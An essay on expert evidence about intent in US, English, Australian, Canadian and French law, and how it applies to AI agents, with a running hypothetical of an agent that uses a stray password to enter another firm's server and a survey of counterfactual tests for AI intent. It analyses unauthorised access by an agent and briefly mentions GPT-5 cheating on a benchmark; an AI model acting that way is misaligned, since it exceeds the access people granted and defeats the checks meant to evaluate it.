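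Fewer judges may have analyzed the problem independently than there are rulings. A 2019 ruling that Alexander quotes repeats a sentence of Kaplan's word for word, and a 2011 ruling in Bexis's survey relied mainly on Kaplan. Most of these cases also involved doctors and scientists commenting on the makers of drugs and medical devices. The rulings are good evidence of how a judge will probably treat an AI evaluator who wants to testify about a developer's intent, but they don't show that no one could have the relevant expertise. A researcher who had studied how software companies respond to safety reports might be allowed to describe the usual practice, as Friedman could have done for share registrations.

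Under *Diaz*, a government agent may tell a criminal jury that most drug couriers know what they are carrying, whereas many civil judges would not let an expert draw any inference about what a company knew. This difference comes from the witness's claimed expertise as well as the type of trial. Flood, the agent in *Diaz*, had at least studied drug traffickers, but the Rezulin doctors had no comparable knowledge of how companies make decisions.

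### The social media cases

The clearest recent example from the technology industry is the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2025), which concern young people who say that social media harmed their mental health. The companies behind Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube tried to exclude eleven experts who would testify that the platforms can cause such harm. Judge Carolyn Kuhl ruled on 22 September 2025 under California's evidence code, which is worded differently from the federal rules but also requires an expert's opinion to help the trier of fact.

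Kuhl was generous to the experts on scientific questions. The companies objected that many of the studies showed only correlations, that one expert had not done a certain type of causal analysis since graduate school, and that the experts had not separated the effects of the platforms' design from the effects of their content. She answered that most of these were points for cross-examination, because a judge should exclude only clearly unreliable opinions and should not choose between competing experts.

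Kuhl was much stricter about state of mind. Gary Goldfield, a senior scientist, had written in his report that the companies "knew or should have known" that children are especially vulnerable to the mental health risks of their platforms. Kuhl excluded that opinion because he had no special skill that would make his view of the companies' knowledge helpful to the jury. But she allowed nearly 40 pages comparing the companies' internal documents with his own findings, as long as he drew no conclusion about what the companies knew.

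She likewise ruled that Kara Bagot, a psychiatrist, could not give an opinion on the companies' intent in designing their platforms, but could testify that certain features "exploit vulnerabilities of adolescence as a developmental stage". "Exploit" may mean only that a feature works because teenagers are impulsive, which a psychiatrist can study, or it may suggest that someone designed the feature to take advantage of them. Jurors could easily hear the second meaning. An expert could avoid this problem by saying that the feature affects teenagers more strongly than adults and explaining why.

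*Social Media Giants Lose Challenge to Experts Testifying on Harm* (Mekelburg, 2025) reports that Kuhl let ten of the eleven experts testify but prohibited all of them from discussing the companies' intent. Her different treatment of the scientific evidence suggests that her concern was the experts' competence to judge intent, not the strength of their evidence. Scientists' training helps them interpret correlational studies, even when they reasonably disagree about what the studies show, but it gives them no advantage over a juror in judging what an executive had in mind.

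None of this keeps the underlying documents from the jury. In a related federal case that state attorneys general brought against Meta, the company asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers to exclude evidence about its internal decisions and knowledge. She refused in 2026, writing that granting the request would "effectively disembowel the case", according to MLex. She did not decide whether an expert may give an opinion on Meta's intent. Daily Journal's *Judge rejects Meta's bid to shield moderation claims under Section 230* reports that she allowed experts and former employees to testify about how Meta moderates content. She also ruled that Meta's internal studies of risk were relevant to whether its public statements were false, but she let the company renew its request in narrower form because some of the material might cause unfair prejudice.

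If the server's owner sued the company that ran the agent, the owner's lawyers could therefore use the company's test reports and emails to prove what managers knew. An expert could explain what the tests measured and whether the entry into the server matched behaviour described in the reports. The jury would decide whether the managers realised that it would happen again, probably without an expert's opinion on the point.

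### England, Australia and Canada

Other common-law countries have also moved away from the old ultimate-issue rule. Buchanan's *Psychiatric Evidence on the Ultimate Issue* describes Rule 704(b) as an exception to a twentieth-century trend towards letting witnesses address the ultimate issue.

In English civil cases, section 3 of the Civil Evidence Act 1972 allows experts to give opinions on any relevant matter within their expertise, including an issue in the proceedings. A judge usually hears these cases without a jury, so there is less reason to fear that the trier of fact will defer too readily to an expert. Judges still decide questions of English law themselves, and civil procedure rules limit expert evidence to what the court reasonably needs to resolve the case.

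The Court of Appeal reached a similar position for criminal trials in R v Stockwell (1993). An expert in facial mapping had compared photographs of the defendant with security-camera images of a robber. The court held that the expert could give his opinion on whether they were the same man, even though that was the question the jury had to answer. The judge should tell jurors that they don't have to accept the opinion. This instruction is a lighter safeguard than excluding the opinion, and it works only if jurors can see how the expert reached his conclusion, as they can to some extent with two photographs.

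English law is more restrictive about expert evidence on how an ordinary mind works. In R v Turner (1975), a man who had killed his girlfriend with a hammer claimed that she had provoked him by telling him she had been unfaithful. He wanted a psychiatrist to testify that he had no mental illness but that his personality and his feelings for her made him likely to lose control. The Court of Appeal upheld the trial judge's refusal to admit this evidence. The court reasoned that jurors can judge how people without a mental illness react to stress, and that an expert's qualifications might lead them to give the opinion more weight than it deserves.

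Turner excludes evidence about a defendant's mind for a different reason than Rule 704(b) does. A psychiatrist in England can give an opinion on the ultimate issue if the defendant has a serious mental illness that jurors would not understand without help, but may be barred from saying anything about a healthy defendant's thinking, even in general terms. An English judge who applied the same reasoning to the managers in the server case would see no need for a psychiatrist or an AI evaluator to explain what the managers had in mind when they released the agent.

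Section 80 of Australia's Evidence Act 1995 abolished both restrictions, so an opinion is not inadmissible only because it is about an ultimate issue or a matter of common knowledge. A judge applying the Act therefore cannot exclude evidence like that of Turner's psychiatrist just because jurors already understand the subject. The main test is in section 79, which requires an expert to have specialised knowledge based on training, study or experience, and to base the opinion wholly or substantially on that knowledge.

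In HG v The Queen (1999), the High Court of Australia applied section 79 strictly. A man accused of sexually abusing a child wanted a psychologist to testify that the child had been abused earlier by someone else. The court upheld the exclusion of this evidence. The psychologist was qualified to recognise signs of abuse, but he had identified the abuser by speculating about the family's history. An AI evaluator who moved from test results to a developer's motives would face the same objection, because expertise in testing models does not qualify someone to explain why people release them.

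The Supreme Court of Canada held in R v Mohan (1994) that expert evidence must be relevant and necessary, come from a properly qualified expert, and break no other rule of exclusion. Evidence is necessary if it covers something that the judge or jury probably could not assess correctly without it, so being helpful is not enough. Canadian courts apply the necessity requirement more strictly the closer an opinion comes to the ultimate issue, and they give special scrutiny to new scientific theories and techniques.

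The defendant in *Mohan* was a paediatrician accused of sexually assaulting four teenage patients. A defence psychiatrist would have testified that the offender probably belonged to a small group with an abnormal psychological profile, and that Mohan did not share its characteristics. The court excluded the evidence because nobody had shown that such offenders have a profile distinctive enough to identify them. The defence reversed the argument in *Diaz* by using a group to show that the defendant was probably innocent. The Canadian court asked whether the group was well defined before deciding whether the jury could hear the evidence. That test protects better against misleading generalisations than checking whether the expert said "most" or "all".

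### France

In French civil cases, a judge who needs help with a technical question of fact appoints a "technician" and decides which questions that person should answer. In the United States, England, Australia and Canada, each side usually finds and pays its own experts, which is why judges there worry so much about witnesses who argue their client's case.

Article 238 of the French Code of Civil Procedure requires the technician to answer the judge's questions and no others, unless the parties agree in writing. It also forbids the technician to make legal assessments. In the server case, a technician could report that the agent found and used a password, and that the company's records contained earlier tests with the same result. The judge would decide whether the company was legally at fault.

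The ban is broad, but breaking it has limited consequences. French courts have held that a legal assessment does not by itself make the technician's report void, and the judge may adopt or reject the technician's view. An American jury might be unable to disregard an expert's improper opinion, whereas a French judge writes a reasoned decision that an appeal court can check. The ban therefore mainly serves to keep the technician to the task the judge has set.

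| Jurisdiction | May an expert give an opinion on the ultimate issue? | Special limit on mental state | Who appoints the expert? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal criminal cases | Yes, with the exception in the next column | Rule 704(b) bars an opinion on whether the defendant had the required mental state | Usually each side; the judge may also appoint one |
| US federal civil cases | Yes, but not a legal conclusion | No special rule, but most judges exclude opinions on what a company knew or intended | Usually each side; the judge may also appoint one |
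| England | Yes, in civil and criminal cases | *Turner* generally excludes psychiatric evidence about how an ordinary mind works | Usually each side; a civil court must give permission and may order one joint expert |
| Australia, under the 1995 Act | Yes | None, but the opinion must rest on specialised knowledge | Usually each side |
| Canada | Yes, with closer scrutiny | None, but the evidence must be necessary | Usually each side |
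| France, civil cases | On technical facts only | None, but the ban on legal assessments covers legal fault and intent | Usually the judge |

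## Do these rules apply when the intent in question is an AI system's?

Rule 704(b) does not stop an expert in a federal criminal trial from saying that an AI agent intended something, because the rule covers only the mental state of "the defendant" and an AI agent cannot be a defendant. It is less clear whether the rule applies if prosecutors charge a company and argue that the agent's intent counts as the company's. Prosecutors may not need that argument, because test results that managers read before the harm can help prove what the managers themselves knew.

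### The server case under Rule 704(b)

Suppose prosecutors charge the manager who released the agent with a crime that requires him to have known it would enter another firm's server. They call an AI evaluator as an expert witness.

| What the evaluator says | Does Rule 704(b) bar it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "The manager knew that the agent would enter the server" | Yes | It is a conclusion about the defendant's knowledge |
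| "Everyone who read these test reports knew it would happen" | Yes, if the manager clearly read them | The group includes the defendant |
| "Most managers who read such reports understand the risk" | No | The jury decides whether this manager was like most |
| "The agent intended to enter the server" | No | The agent is not the defendant |
| "The agent entered the server in 280 of 400 repeat runs" | No | It describes conduct, with no opinion on anyone's mind |

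In *Diaz*, the Supreme Court read the rule as covering opinions about "a particular person", the defendant. According to Justice Gorsuch's dissent, the government conceded that an expert may not give the forbidden opinion about a hypothetical person who matches the defendant's description. But "the defendant" cannot be read to include software. *Operational Agency* explains that federal criminal law applies to legal persons and that current law treats an AI system as property. Idaho and Utah statutes deny AI legal personhood.

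The reasoning behind the rule also applies poorly to AI agents. Gorsuch wrote that Congress thought jurors could work out a defendant's state of mind without an expert. Jurors have spent their lives guessing what other people are thinking, but few have experience judging why an AI agent used a password it found.

That does not make the fourth statement in the table good evidence. The charge requires knowledge by the manager, so the prosecution does not have to prove the agent's "intent". Jurors who hear the word may attribute the agent's intent to the manager. A judge could exclude the statement under Rule 403 for that reason, or under Rule 702 if the evaluator has no reliable method to support it. The defence might want the statement more than the prosecution does, since an agent with its own aim sounds like one the manager did not control.

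### When the company is the defendant

A company has no mind, so courts attribute to it the mental states of people who work for it. *Operational Agency* describes two ways they do this. Under respondeat superior, which the US Supreme Court extended to crimes in 1909, a company is liable for what its employees do within the scope of their jobs. Under the other approach, courts treat the intent of high-level officials as the company's own. A prosecutor could argue that an AI agent was doing an employee's work and that its intent should therefore be attributed to the company. If the court agreed, a finding that the agent intended to enter a server would supply the mental element of the crime.

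The defence would object that expert testimony about the agent's intent is indirectly an opinion about the defendant's state of mind. As Justice Thomas's arson example shows, an expert can break the rule without naming the defendant. The prosecution would answer that the expert described only the agent, and that the law attributed the agent's intent to the company. The defence has the better argument if that attribution is automatic, because a jury that accepted the expert's opinion would have nothing left to decide about the company's guilty mind. Its argument is weaker if jurors must still decide, for example, whether the agent stayed within the authority the company gave it.

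*Diaz* does not settle this question, because the defendant was a person charged over her own knowledge. The UK Supreme Court remarked in 2018 that courts can identify the "governing mind" of a corporation and "will no doubt be able to do the same for robots". SCL's *Explainable machine learning* (2020) quotes the remark and adds that the issue had not arisen in UK courts by December 2020. The remark includes no method for identifying a robot's governing mind, which might be a human's.

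A prosecutor would also have to show that the agent is one whose mental state the law can attribute to someone else. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) quotes the standard American definition of agency, which requires the agent to consent to act on the principal's behalf. Software cannot consent in that sense, but Kolt still finds agency law useful for identifying problems such as how much authority an AI agent has. Desai and Riedl are more sceptical. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026) uses agency law as a list of harms to avoid, but argues that AI agents are fundamentally software and that applying the law to them directly is not the best way to understand or manage them. A court that attributed an AI agent's intent to a company would therefore be extending the law of agency.

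### From many runs to one

Suppose evaluators give the agent the customer's task 400 times after the incident, and it enters the server in 280 runs, or 70%. An expert could report this figure without violating Rule 704(b). Even if the agent entered the server in all 400 runs, the figure would not raise the problem with "all" that arose in *Diaz*, because it describes the agent's conduct.

The 70% figure is better evidence than the agent's claim about "most" drug couriers because someone has measured it and the defence can repeat the measurement. The test runs also all involve the same model, whereas each courier is a different person. But the figure is useful only if the test conditions match those of the disputed run. The model version, the customer's instructions, the tools and the web pages the AI read could all affect the result. GPT-5's cheating rate in *ImpossibleBench* depended heavily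 on the wording of the prompt, so one extra line in the customer's request might make the 70% irrelevant.

Even with a perfect match, the value of the figure depends on what the two sides dispute:

- **Whether the agent entered the server.** If the company blames a human intruder, the 70% makes the agent a plausible culprit. If the server's logs already prove that the agent did it, the figure adds nothing.
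- **Why it entered.** The rate is almost no help. An agent that wrongly took the password to be part of its instructions might enter in 70% of runs, and so might one that was looking for a way in. The 280 entries are not 280 independent signs of intent either, because a single misreading that training built into the model can recur in every run.
- **What the manager knew.** Tests that took place after the incident cannot show what he knew before it. They can show what he would have learned if he had tested the agent, which matters if the claim is for negligence.

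The 120 runs without an entry show that the task does not force the agent to use the password, but they do not establish that the agent considered using it and held back, because a language model's output can vary by chance between runs with identical instructions.

### Where the mental element could come from

Lawyers have proposed several ways to satisfy a rule that requires intent or knowledge when an AI system did the act. The proposals differ in whose state of mind they use, and some do not require an actual state of mind.

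*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) starts from the premise that today's AI programs do not have intentions as humans do. If liability depended on intention, a company might escape it by giving a person's work to a program. Ayres and Balkin propose that the law should presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Tort law already does something similar with people who act knowing that harm is substantially certain. Where a rule would require purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human, Ayres and Balkin would ask whether the people who designed and used the program took reasonable care. In the server case, the court would ask whether unauthorised entry was foreseeable and whether the company did enough to prevent it, and would not need testimony about the agent's intent.

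They defend this by arguing that the law looks into a person's actual thoughts partly to avoid frightening people out of lawful behaviour. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, the Supreme Court required prosecutors in an online threats case to show that the defendant understood he was putting others in fear, partly because speakers might otherwise censor themselves. This reason does not apply to a program, which has no liberty to protect and cannot be frightened into silence.

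The main objection is that programs do not pay damages or go to prison. Ayres and Balkin call humans the real parties in interest, and fear of liability can deter humans from useful work. That risk is tolerable in civil cases, where negligence and product liability already judge people by what was reasonable. Their two detailed examples, defamation and copyright, are civil. In a criminal trial, the proposal would replace proof of knowledge with proof of carelessness. Gorsuch also notes in his *Diaz* dissent that a judge may not tell jurors they must presume a defendant's state of mind from particular facts. A presumption that the agent intended the entry, combined with a rule that its intent is the company's, would come close to such an instruction.

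Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, take a more selective approach, offering factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional under a particular legal doctrine. As the law firm Jones Walker explains, they separate whether an AI system is a legal person from how the law assigns intent, so a court can decide the second without granting personhood. They draw on experiments in which AI agents persisted with goals, so evaluation findings could be important evidence under their approach. However, a company could not easily predict how a court would weigh the factors, which is a particular problem in criminal law because people should be able to know in advance what it forbids.

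#### The programmer's state of mind

Another approach is to look for the intent of the person who wrote or ordered the program. The Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) did this in *Quoine v B2C2*, a dispute over cryptocurrency trades. B2C2's trading program had sold Ether for Bitcoin at prices far above the market, and Quoine, which ran the exchange, reversed the trades. Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the buyers had made a mistake that B2C2 knew about. But two programs had made the contracts, and no human at B2C2 knew about the trades beforehand.

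The court asked whether B2C2's programmer wrote the program when he knew, or ought to have known, that only a mistaken buyer would accept such an offer, and whether he was trying to exploit such a mistake. He did not have to foresee the particular mistake. "Programmers are not expected to be prophets," the judges wrote, so knowledge of the type of mistake could be enough. The relevant period continued after the programming was finished, so someone who later learned of the problem and let the program run to profit from it could not rely on earlier ignorance. The majority upheld Quoine's liability for reversing the trades, according to Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020).

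The main objection is that the ruling concerned deterministic programs, which always produce the same output from the same input. The court relied on this property when it inferred what the programmer had in mind from what the program did. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law on Unilateral Mistakes in Singapore* examines systems without it. A language model may respond differently to identical requests, and nobody at the company in the server case wrote an instruction to use stray passwords. The developer's state of mind at the time of programming may therefore reveal nothing about the entry. The objection is weaker against the court's point about later knowledge, because a developer can learn from tests about behavior it never programmed.

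The programmer approach works much better when someone asked for the behaviour. In the Seventh Circuit's *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017), a commodities trader had commissioned a program that placed small orders on one side of the market and large ones on the other. The large orders created a false impression of supply or demand. A trader commits the crime of spoofing by placing an order that he means to cancel before the trade goes through, as Justia's *United States v. Coscia* (2017) explains. Prosecutors therefore had to prove what Coscia intended for orders that a computer placed and cancelled.

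They did this largely with the program. It cancelled the large orders after a certain time, once the small orders had gone through, or as soon as anyone accepted one of the large ones. The law firm Perkins Coie reports that only 0.08% of Coscia's large orders on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange went through. The program's designer, Jeremiah Park, also told the jury that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy", according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Cleary Gottlieb Discusses Federal Spoofing Conviction* (2017). The jury convicted Coscia, who received a 36-month sentence, and the appeals court upheld the conviction.

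Nobody had to decide whether the program intended anything. Park could describe the request without giving an opinion on Coscia's state of mind, which the jury could infer. But this method depends on a person having chosen the behaviour. Prosecutors could follow *Coscia* closely if the manager in the server case had written "use any password you find" in the agent's instructions. The agent's behaviour would be much weaker evidence of the manager's intent if the tendency arose in training and nobody wanted it.

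#### Operational agency

*Operational Agency* tries to deal with such cases by proposing a legal fiction that lets courts use features of an AI system as evidence of human fault. It treats the system's goal-directedness as a proxy for intent, its ability to predict outcomes as a proxy for foresight, and its safety features as a proxy for the standard of care. A graph then connects the system's actions to the developers, deployers and users who influenced them.

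In the article's main example, a user asks an AI system for a report on market trends, and the system creates other agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The agents cannot be defendants, the user gave a harmless instruction, and the developer can say the system has many lawful uses. The graph is useful here because a court using it must ask what each person did, such as who let the system create other agents and who left out a check on copying.

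But the goal-directedness of the copying agents does not show that any human wanted the copying. The finding would be the same if the developer had designed the agents to ignore copyright, had failed to notice that they did, or had tried to stop them and failed. These possibilities involve quite different levels of fault. Only further evidence about the developer can distinguish them, and a court that has that evidence may not need the fiction. Calling a feature of the system a "proxy for intent" also makes it easier for jurors to infer intent without that evidence. The safety features are a more convincing proxy, since somebody chose to include them or leave them out.

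### Test results as proof of what the developer knew

The simplest way to establish a mental element is to rely only on the states of mind of the people involved. Suppose an evaluation team reported in March that the agent had used stray passwords in 12 of 400 runs. The manager opened the report, asked no questions and approved the release in April. In May the agent entered the server.

An evaluator can explain the test, and emails and access records can show who received the report and when. The jury decides whether the manager was aware of the risk and chose to ignore it, in both criminal and civil trials. *Quoine* supports the general idea, since the court was willing to consider what a person learned while the program was running. But it was a contract case, where a judge could find actual knowledge if a party was "probably aware" of the mistake, and a criminal jury needs much stronger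 proof.

The report would usually be better evidence of recklessness than of knowledge, because a rate of 3% did not make the manager practically certain that this server would be affected. But a 3% chance may still have been a substantial risk that he had no good reason to take. Even an imperfect test can be useful evidence of recklessness. If the test exaggerated the risk, he still had a warning, although he could say that he had good reason to distrust it.

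It also matters who read the report. An engineer on the evaluation team may have understood it while the manager never saw it. That would help the manager if he were on trial. Whether it would help the company could depend on whether the court attributed ordinary employees' knowledge to the company or only that of senior officers.

Test results can protect a developer too. Suppose the company added a safeguard after the March report, repeated the test and found no entries in 400 runs. The highest rate p that is still reasonably compatible with this result, at the usual 95% level of confidence, satisfies:

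(1 − p)⁴⁰⁰ = 0.05

This gives p ≈ 0.75%, which could still mean 75 entries in 10,000 tasks. The clean result is good evidence that the manager took the warning seriously and believed the safeguard worked, but it does not show that the agent was safe.

### Does this discourage testing?

A manager may prefer not to commission a test report that could help convict him. A company that never tested its agent has no document showing that it knew about the passwords.

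This objection has a good answer in civil cases, because a claimant who relies on negligence does not have to prove that the company knew about the risk, only that a careful company would have discovered and dealt with it. Failing to test can be careless, and Ayres and Balkin would give designers an explicit duty to test thoroughly. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) argues that companies will invest in better testing if they may have to pay for negligent testing. This is a prediction from legal theory, but it is plausible if courts do hold untested products against their makers.

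The reply is weaker for crimes that require knowledge or recklessness. A manager who never tested the agent may be merely negligent, while one who tested it and released it despite a bad result may be reckless. Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, US courts can treat a person as knowing a fact if he strongly suspected it and deliberately avoided confirming it, but the doctrine would not cover a manager who gave the matter no thought. The incentive not to test largely disappears if the law requires testing, because a manager who remains ignorant then breaks a rule. Courts can also reduce it by giving real weight to what a company did after a bad result, so that testing and fixing the agent is legally safer than not testing it.

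### California's ban on blaming the AI

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing in their defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*.

The committee knew of no defendant who had succeeded with this defence, but it cited Air Canada's attempt. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay $812.02 in damages and fees.

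TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill because courts might read it as excluding any evidence about how an AI system behaved, including evidence on whether the harm was foreseeable. The committee replied that defendants could still present relevant evidence. The Senate still amended the bill on 2 September 2025 to clarify its effect on other defences and evidence (California Legislature floor analysis, 2025). The final text allows defendants to present any other affirmative defence, including evidence on causation and foreseeability, and evidence that someone else was at fault.

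In the server case, the company could not deny liability on the ground that the agent had acted by itself. It could argue that an outsider had planted the instruction on a web page, or that careful testing had given no sign that the agent would use stray passwords. The barred argument may be hard to distinguish from a permitted one. "The agent invented this strategy itself" sounds like the barred argument, but the same fact may help to show that nobody could have foreseen the entry. The company's lawyers would do better to present the test results and explain what those results had led the company to expect.

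AB 316 does not supply a missing mental element either. It applies to claims by plaintiffs, who must still prove every part of their case, and it does not attribute the agent's intent to the company. If the server's owner brings a claim that requires the company to have known about the entries, the owner must still prove that someone at the company knew.

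## Can a test show that an AI system intended an outcome?

A test can provide good evidence that an AI system acted to bring about an outcome. Evaluators arrange for the outcome to happen whether or not the system acts, then check whether it still acts the same way. If it stops, the outcome was probably one of its reasons for acting. This finding is closest to direct intent, or purpose in the Model Penal Code, as long as "intent" means functional intent. Oblique intent is harder to test for because it depends on what the system predicted.

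### Guaranteeing the outcome

Most formal definitions of intent for AI systems are counterfactual, meaning that they compare what happened with what would have happened if something had been different. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, start from a simple version. An agent intended an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would have made the other action just as good for the agent:

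U(a) ≤ U(a′ with o guaranteed)

Here a is the action the agent took, a′ is the alternative, o is the outcome, and U is how much the agent values the result.

The main example is Bob, who sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance. He knows that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose Bob values the payout at 100, the loss of his garage at -20, and the loss of Alice's car at -5 because he feels bad about it.

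| What would happen anyway | Value of starting the fire | Value of doing nothing | Does Bob start the fire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75 | 0 | Yes |
| Bob gets the insurance money | 75 | 100 | No |
| Something destroys Alice's car | 75 | −5 | Yes |

Bob would not start the fire if he were getting the money anyway, so he intended to get the money. He would still start it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he did not intend to destroy the car. An English court might still find that he intended to destroy it, because oblique intent covers a side effect that he knew was virtually certain. Ward and colleagues deliberately define only direct intent.

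Their definition does cover the steps an agent takes towards its goal. A robot that fetches coffee has to get the beans, operate the machine and avoid being switched off. It intends each of these steps, because it would skip any that were going to happen anyway. In the server case, entering the server was a step towards getting the freight prices, so the agent intended the entry as well as the finished list. A lawyer could not rebut this by saying that the agent only wanted the prices. The law treats people the same way. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, cites a 1960 English case in which a man bribed a mayor to expose corruption. The court held that he had still intended to corrupt a public official.

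### Several reasons, chance and mistaken beliefs

The simple definition can fail when someone acts for several reasons. In another example from Ward and colleagues, Alice gives money to charity because she wants to help people, look good to her friends and get a tax deduction. No single benefit would be enough to make her donate. Suppose each is worth 5 to her and the donation costs 8, so that donating is worth 7 overall. If she were going to get the tax deduction anyway, keeping her money would be worth 5 and donating would still be worth 7, so she would still donate. The simple definition therefore implies that she did not intend to get the deduction, and the same reasoning implies that she did not intend either of the other benefits.

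Under the refined definition, an agent intended an outcome if it belongs to a set of outcomes that would together make the alternative just as good, and every outcome in the set is needed for that. Any two of Alice's benefits form such a set, because together they are worth 10. Each benefit belongs to at least one of these pairs, so she intended all three. Her donation also signs her up for the charity's newsletter, which she does not care about. She did not intend that, because adding the newsletter to a set never affects whether the set makes the alternative just as good.

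This refinement makes testing harder. Evaluators who guarantee one outcome at a time could miss a reason that matters only in combination with others. Ten possible outcomes form 1,023 sets, and Ward and colleagues accept that checking every set is impractical.

The full definition also accounts for chance. Suppose a spy sends signals that lead enemy submarines into minefields. Sometimes a signal does not arrive, and the submarine picks a direction at random and enters a minefield anyway. The spy wanted this to happen but did not intentionally cause it, because it would have happened whatever he did. The definition therefore identifies the circumstances in which the agent was acting to bring about the outcome, and again includes only those it needs.

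Intent also depends on what the agent believes. Suppose Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. On the way, he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead but did not intend this killing, because he did not know who the pedestrian was.

### The flaw in an earlier definition

Ward and colleagues built on a definition that Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner published in 2018. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, restates it in three parts. An agent intends a particular outcome if:

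1. it acted in order to affect whether that kind of outcome happened, which the definition checks by guaranteeing results, much as in Bob's case;
2. its action could produce the outcome; and
3. no other possible result of the action would have been better for it.

The third part causes problems. Suppose an algorithm chooses videos and gets a reward when the user watches them. It gets a higher reward when the user falls asleep with the app running, but it cannot make anyone fall asleep. Ward and colleagues point out that, under the 2018 definition, the algorithm intends the user to "watch" only when the user is asleep, because that is the best result. It does not intend the user to watch when it has shown addictive videos to make the user watch. Their own definition reverses both answers, because an agent cannot intentionally cause something it believes it cannot influence. Ashton also finds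 the third part too demanding, since an agent can act for a result that is good enough but not the best possible.

### When behaviour reveals the reason

The table about Bob assumes that we know how much he values each result. Nobody knows this for a real AI system, so Ward and colleagues also define intent purely by behaviour. An agent behaviourally intends an outcome if it changes what it does once the outcome is guaranteed. As before, the set of outcomes must not include any unnecessary ones.

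They prove that this matches the agent's actual reasons under two assumptions. The agent must always choose the best available course of action, however the evaluators change the situation, and it must prefer one course to another only if the first is strictly better. For the more important half of the proof, suppose the agent switches to a new action once the outcome is guaranteed. Because the agent always chooses the best action, it would not have switched if the old action were still better. The new action must therefore be at least as good, which is what the original definition requires.

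Real systems do not always choose the best action. One might change its behaviour because the new information confused it, and the definition would still count this as intent. The definition would also apply to a thermostat that turns off the heating when someone lights a fire. Ward and colleagues say the definition is better suited to systems that behave more like rational agents, and that it is unclear how far language models do.

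### Tests on a game-playing agent and GPT-4

Ward and colleagues first apply their definition to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player must collect a coin while avoiding obstacles. Researchers had trained one agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they put the coin directly in front of the agent, it ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. Getting the coin was therefore not enough of a reason for its behaviour. An agent trained with coins in many different places did change course to collect them. Both agents could seem to be pursuing the coin in an ordinary level, so the researchers could distinguish them only by moving it.

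They then tested GPT-4, a language model from 2023, by adding a fact to the prompt that made an outcome certain:

- **Aspirin.** A user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call the emergency services and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. This suggests that it had first held back in order to get the user to seek help.
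- **Banana.** GPT-4 had instructions to make the user say "banana", and it hinted at the word. It stopped when the user said "banana" but carried on when the user said "apple". The second result is a useful control, because it shows that mentioning any fruit was not enough to change GPT-4's behaviour.
- **Monkey.** GPT-4 also learned that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". It steered the user towards "monkey" first and then moved on to "banana", so it treated the first word as a step towards the second.
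- **Explosives.** GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4. When the user added "I already know how to make C-4", it refused. Applied mechanically, the definition implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user how to make C-4.

Ward and colleagues offer two explanations for the last result. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the text was about until the user named the explosive. If so, it was in the same position as Louis and did not intend to teach anyone to make C-4. Or it may have known all along, and the word "C-4" made it give more weight to avoiding harm than to being helpful. In that case, the teaching may have been intentional. The test cannot distinguish these explanations, because the added sentence both guaranteed the outcome and named the explosive.

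These demonstrations use individual conversations, so they provide no success or error rates. They show how to design a test, but they are weak evidence about GPT-4's general behaviour.

Evaluators could run a stronger version in the server case. Suppose they gave the agent the customer's task 400 times in each of three versions and got these results:

| Version of the task | Runs in which the agent entered the server |
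|---|---|
| Original task | 280 of 400 |
| The freight prices are already in the agent's folder | 8 of 400 |
| An unrelated document is in the folder | 276 of 400 |

These results would be strong evidence that the agent entered the server to get the prices, since an extra file made almost no difference unless it contained the prices. But they would not show that the agent recognised the entry as unauthorised. An agent that thought the password was part of its instructions could produce the same three numbers. The evaluators could add a note saying that the password belongs to the other firm and that outsiders may not use it. If the agent still entered the server, this innocent explanation would be much less plausible. If it stopped, the result would be ambiguous, as with C-4, because the note might have corrected a mistake or changed the agent's priorities.

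### Definitions written for legal use

Ashton bases his definitions on English cases, Law Commission proposals and the Model Penal Code to make them more likely to match what a court would decide. For direct intent, he requires that the agent could have acted differently, could observe or infer the result, foresaw that its action could cause the result, and aimed at the result. The result does not have to be likely, so an assassin who fires from so far away that he will probably miss still intends to kill.

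The weak point in Ashton's definition is its account of aiming. An agent aims at a result if it wants the result, or if it had an alternative that it expected to be less likely to cause the result. Ashton argues that courts already infer aim from choice in this way, as when someone points a loaded gun at another person's head and fires. But taken literally, the second condition covers far too much. Bob could have left the garage alone, which would have been safer for Alice's car, so he would directly intend to destroy the car. Anyone who drives to work when they could have stayed at home would directly intend a fatal accident. Ashton recognises part of the problem, noting that a self-driving car that followed this rule might never leave the garage. Evaluators who want to report direct intent should rely on the first condition and establish it with a test like Ward and colleagues'.

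Ashton's account of oblique intent is more useful, partly because Ward and colleagues leave it out. Suppose the agent takes action a in order to cause y, and x is a side effect. In the formal version in Ashton's second article, the agent obliquely intends x if either of these probabilities, according to the agent's own beliefs, is above a threshold C:

P(x given a) > C, or P(x given a and y) > C

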